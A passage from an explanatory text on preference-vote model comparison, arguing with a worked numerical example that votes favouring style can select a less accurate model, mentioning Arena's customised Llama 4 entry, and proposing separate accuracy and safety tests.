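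Such a team can still run a separate test in each group and divide δ among the groups. If the groups have different winners, the team will know that their preferences conflict, but it can't tell from the votes whose preference should count.

### Preferred, true and safe

A δ-correct procedure limits the chance of being wrong about what these judges prefer when asked in this way. The version they prefer may still be less accurate or less safe than another. Petrova and colleagues cite evidence that human feedback gives too little weight to factual errors and favours assertive answers. In their own study, 65 per cent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10 per cent for the overall winner. Ordinary conversations seem to give people little basis for telling models apart on safety.

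Suppose policy A makes a factual error in 10 per cent of its answers and policy B in 2 per cent. Judges notice one in five of these errors, and when they do, they choose the other answer. Otherwise they choose A 55 per cent of the time because they prefer its style. A wins about 54 per cent of votes, although it makes five times as many errors. Even if judges noticed every error, A would still win 50.4 per cent, because each comparison counts as one vote whether the judge rejects an answer for a dangerous mistake or for a slightly dull sentence.

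Developers can also train a model to win votes. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena that Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. If judges prefer such a version, a δ-correct test that selects it is correct, and more votes would not show whether the model's answers are true.

Accuracy and safety therefore need their own tests, with expert judges or questions that have known answers. For example, if a version gives no dangerous answers to 299 randomly chosen test prompts, the team can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of dangerous answers on such prompts is below 1 per cent. The team can then limit the vote to the versions that pass.
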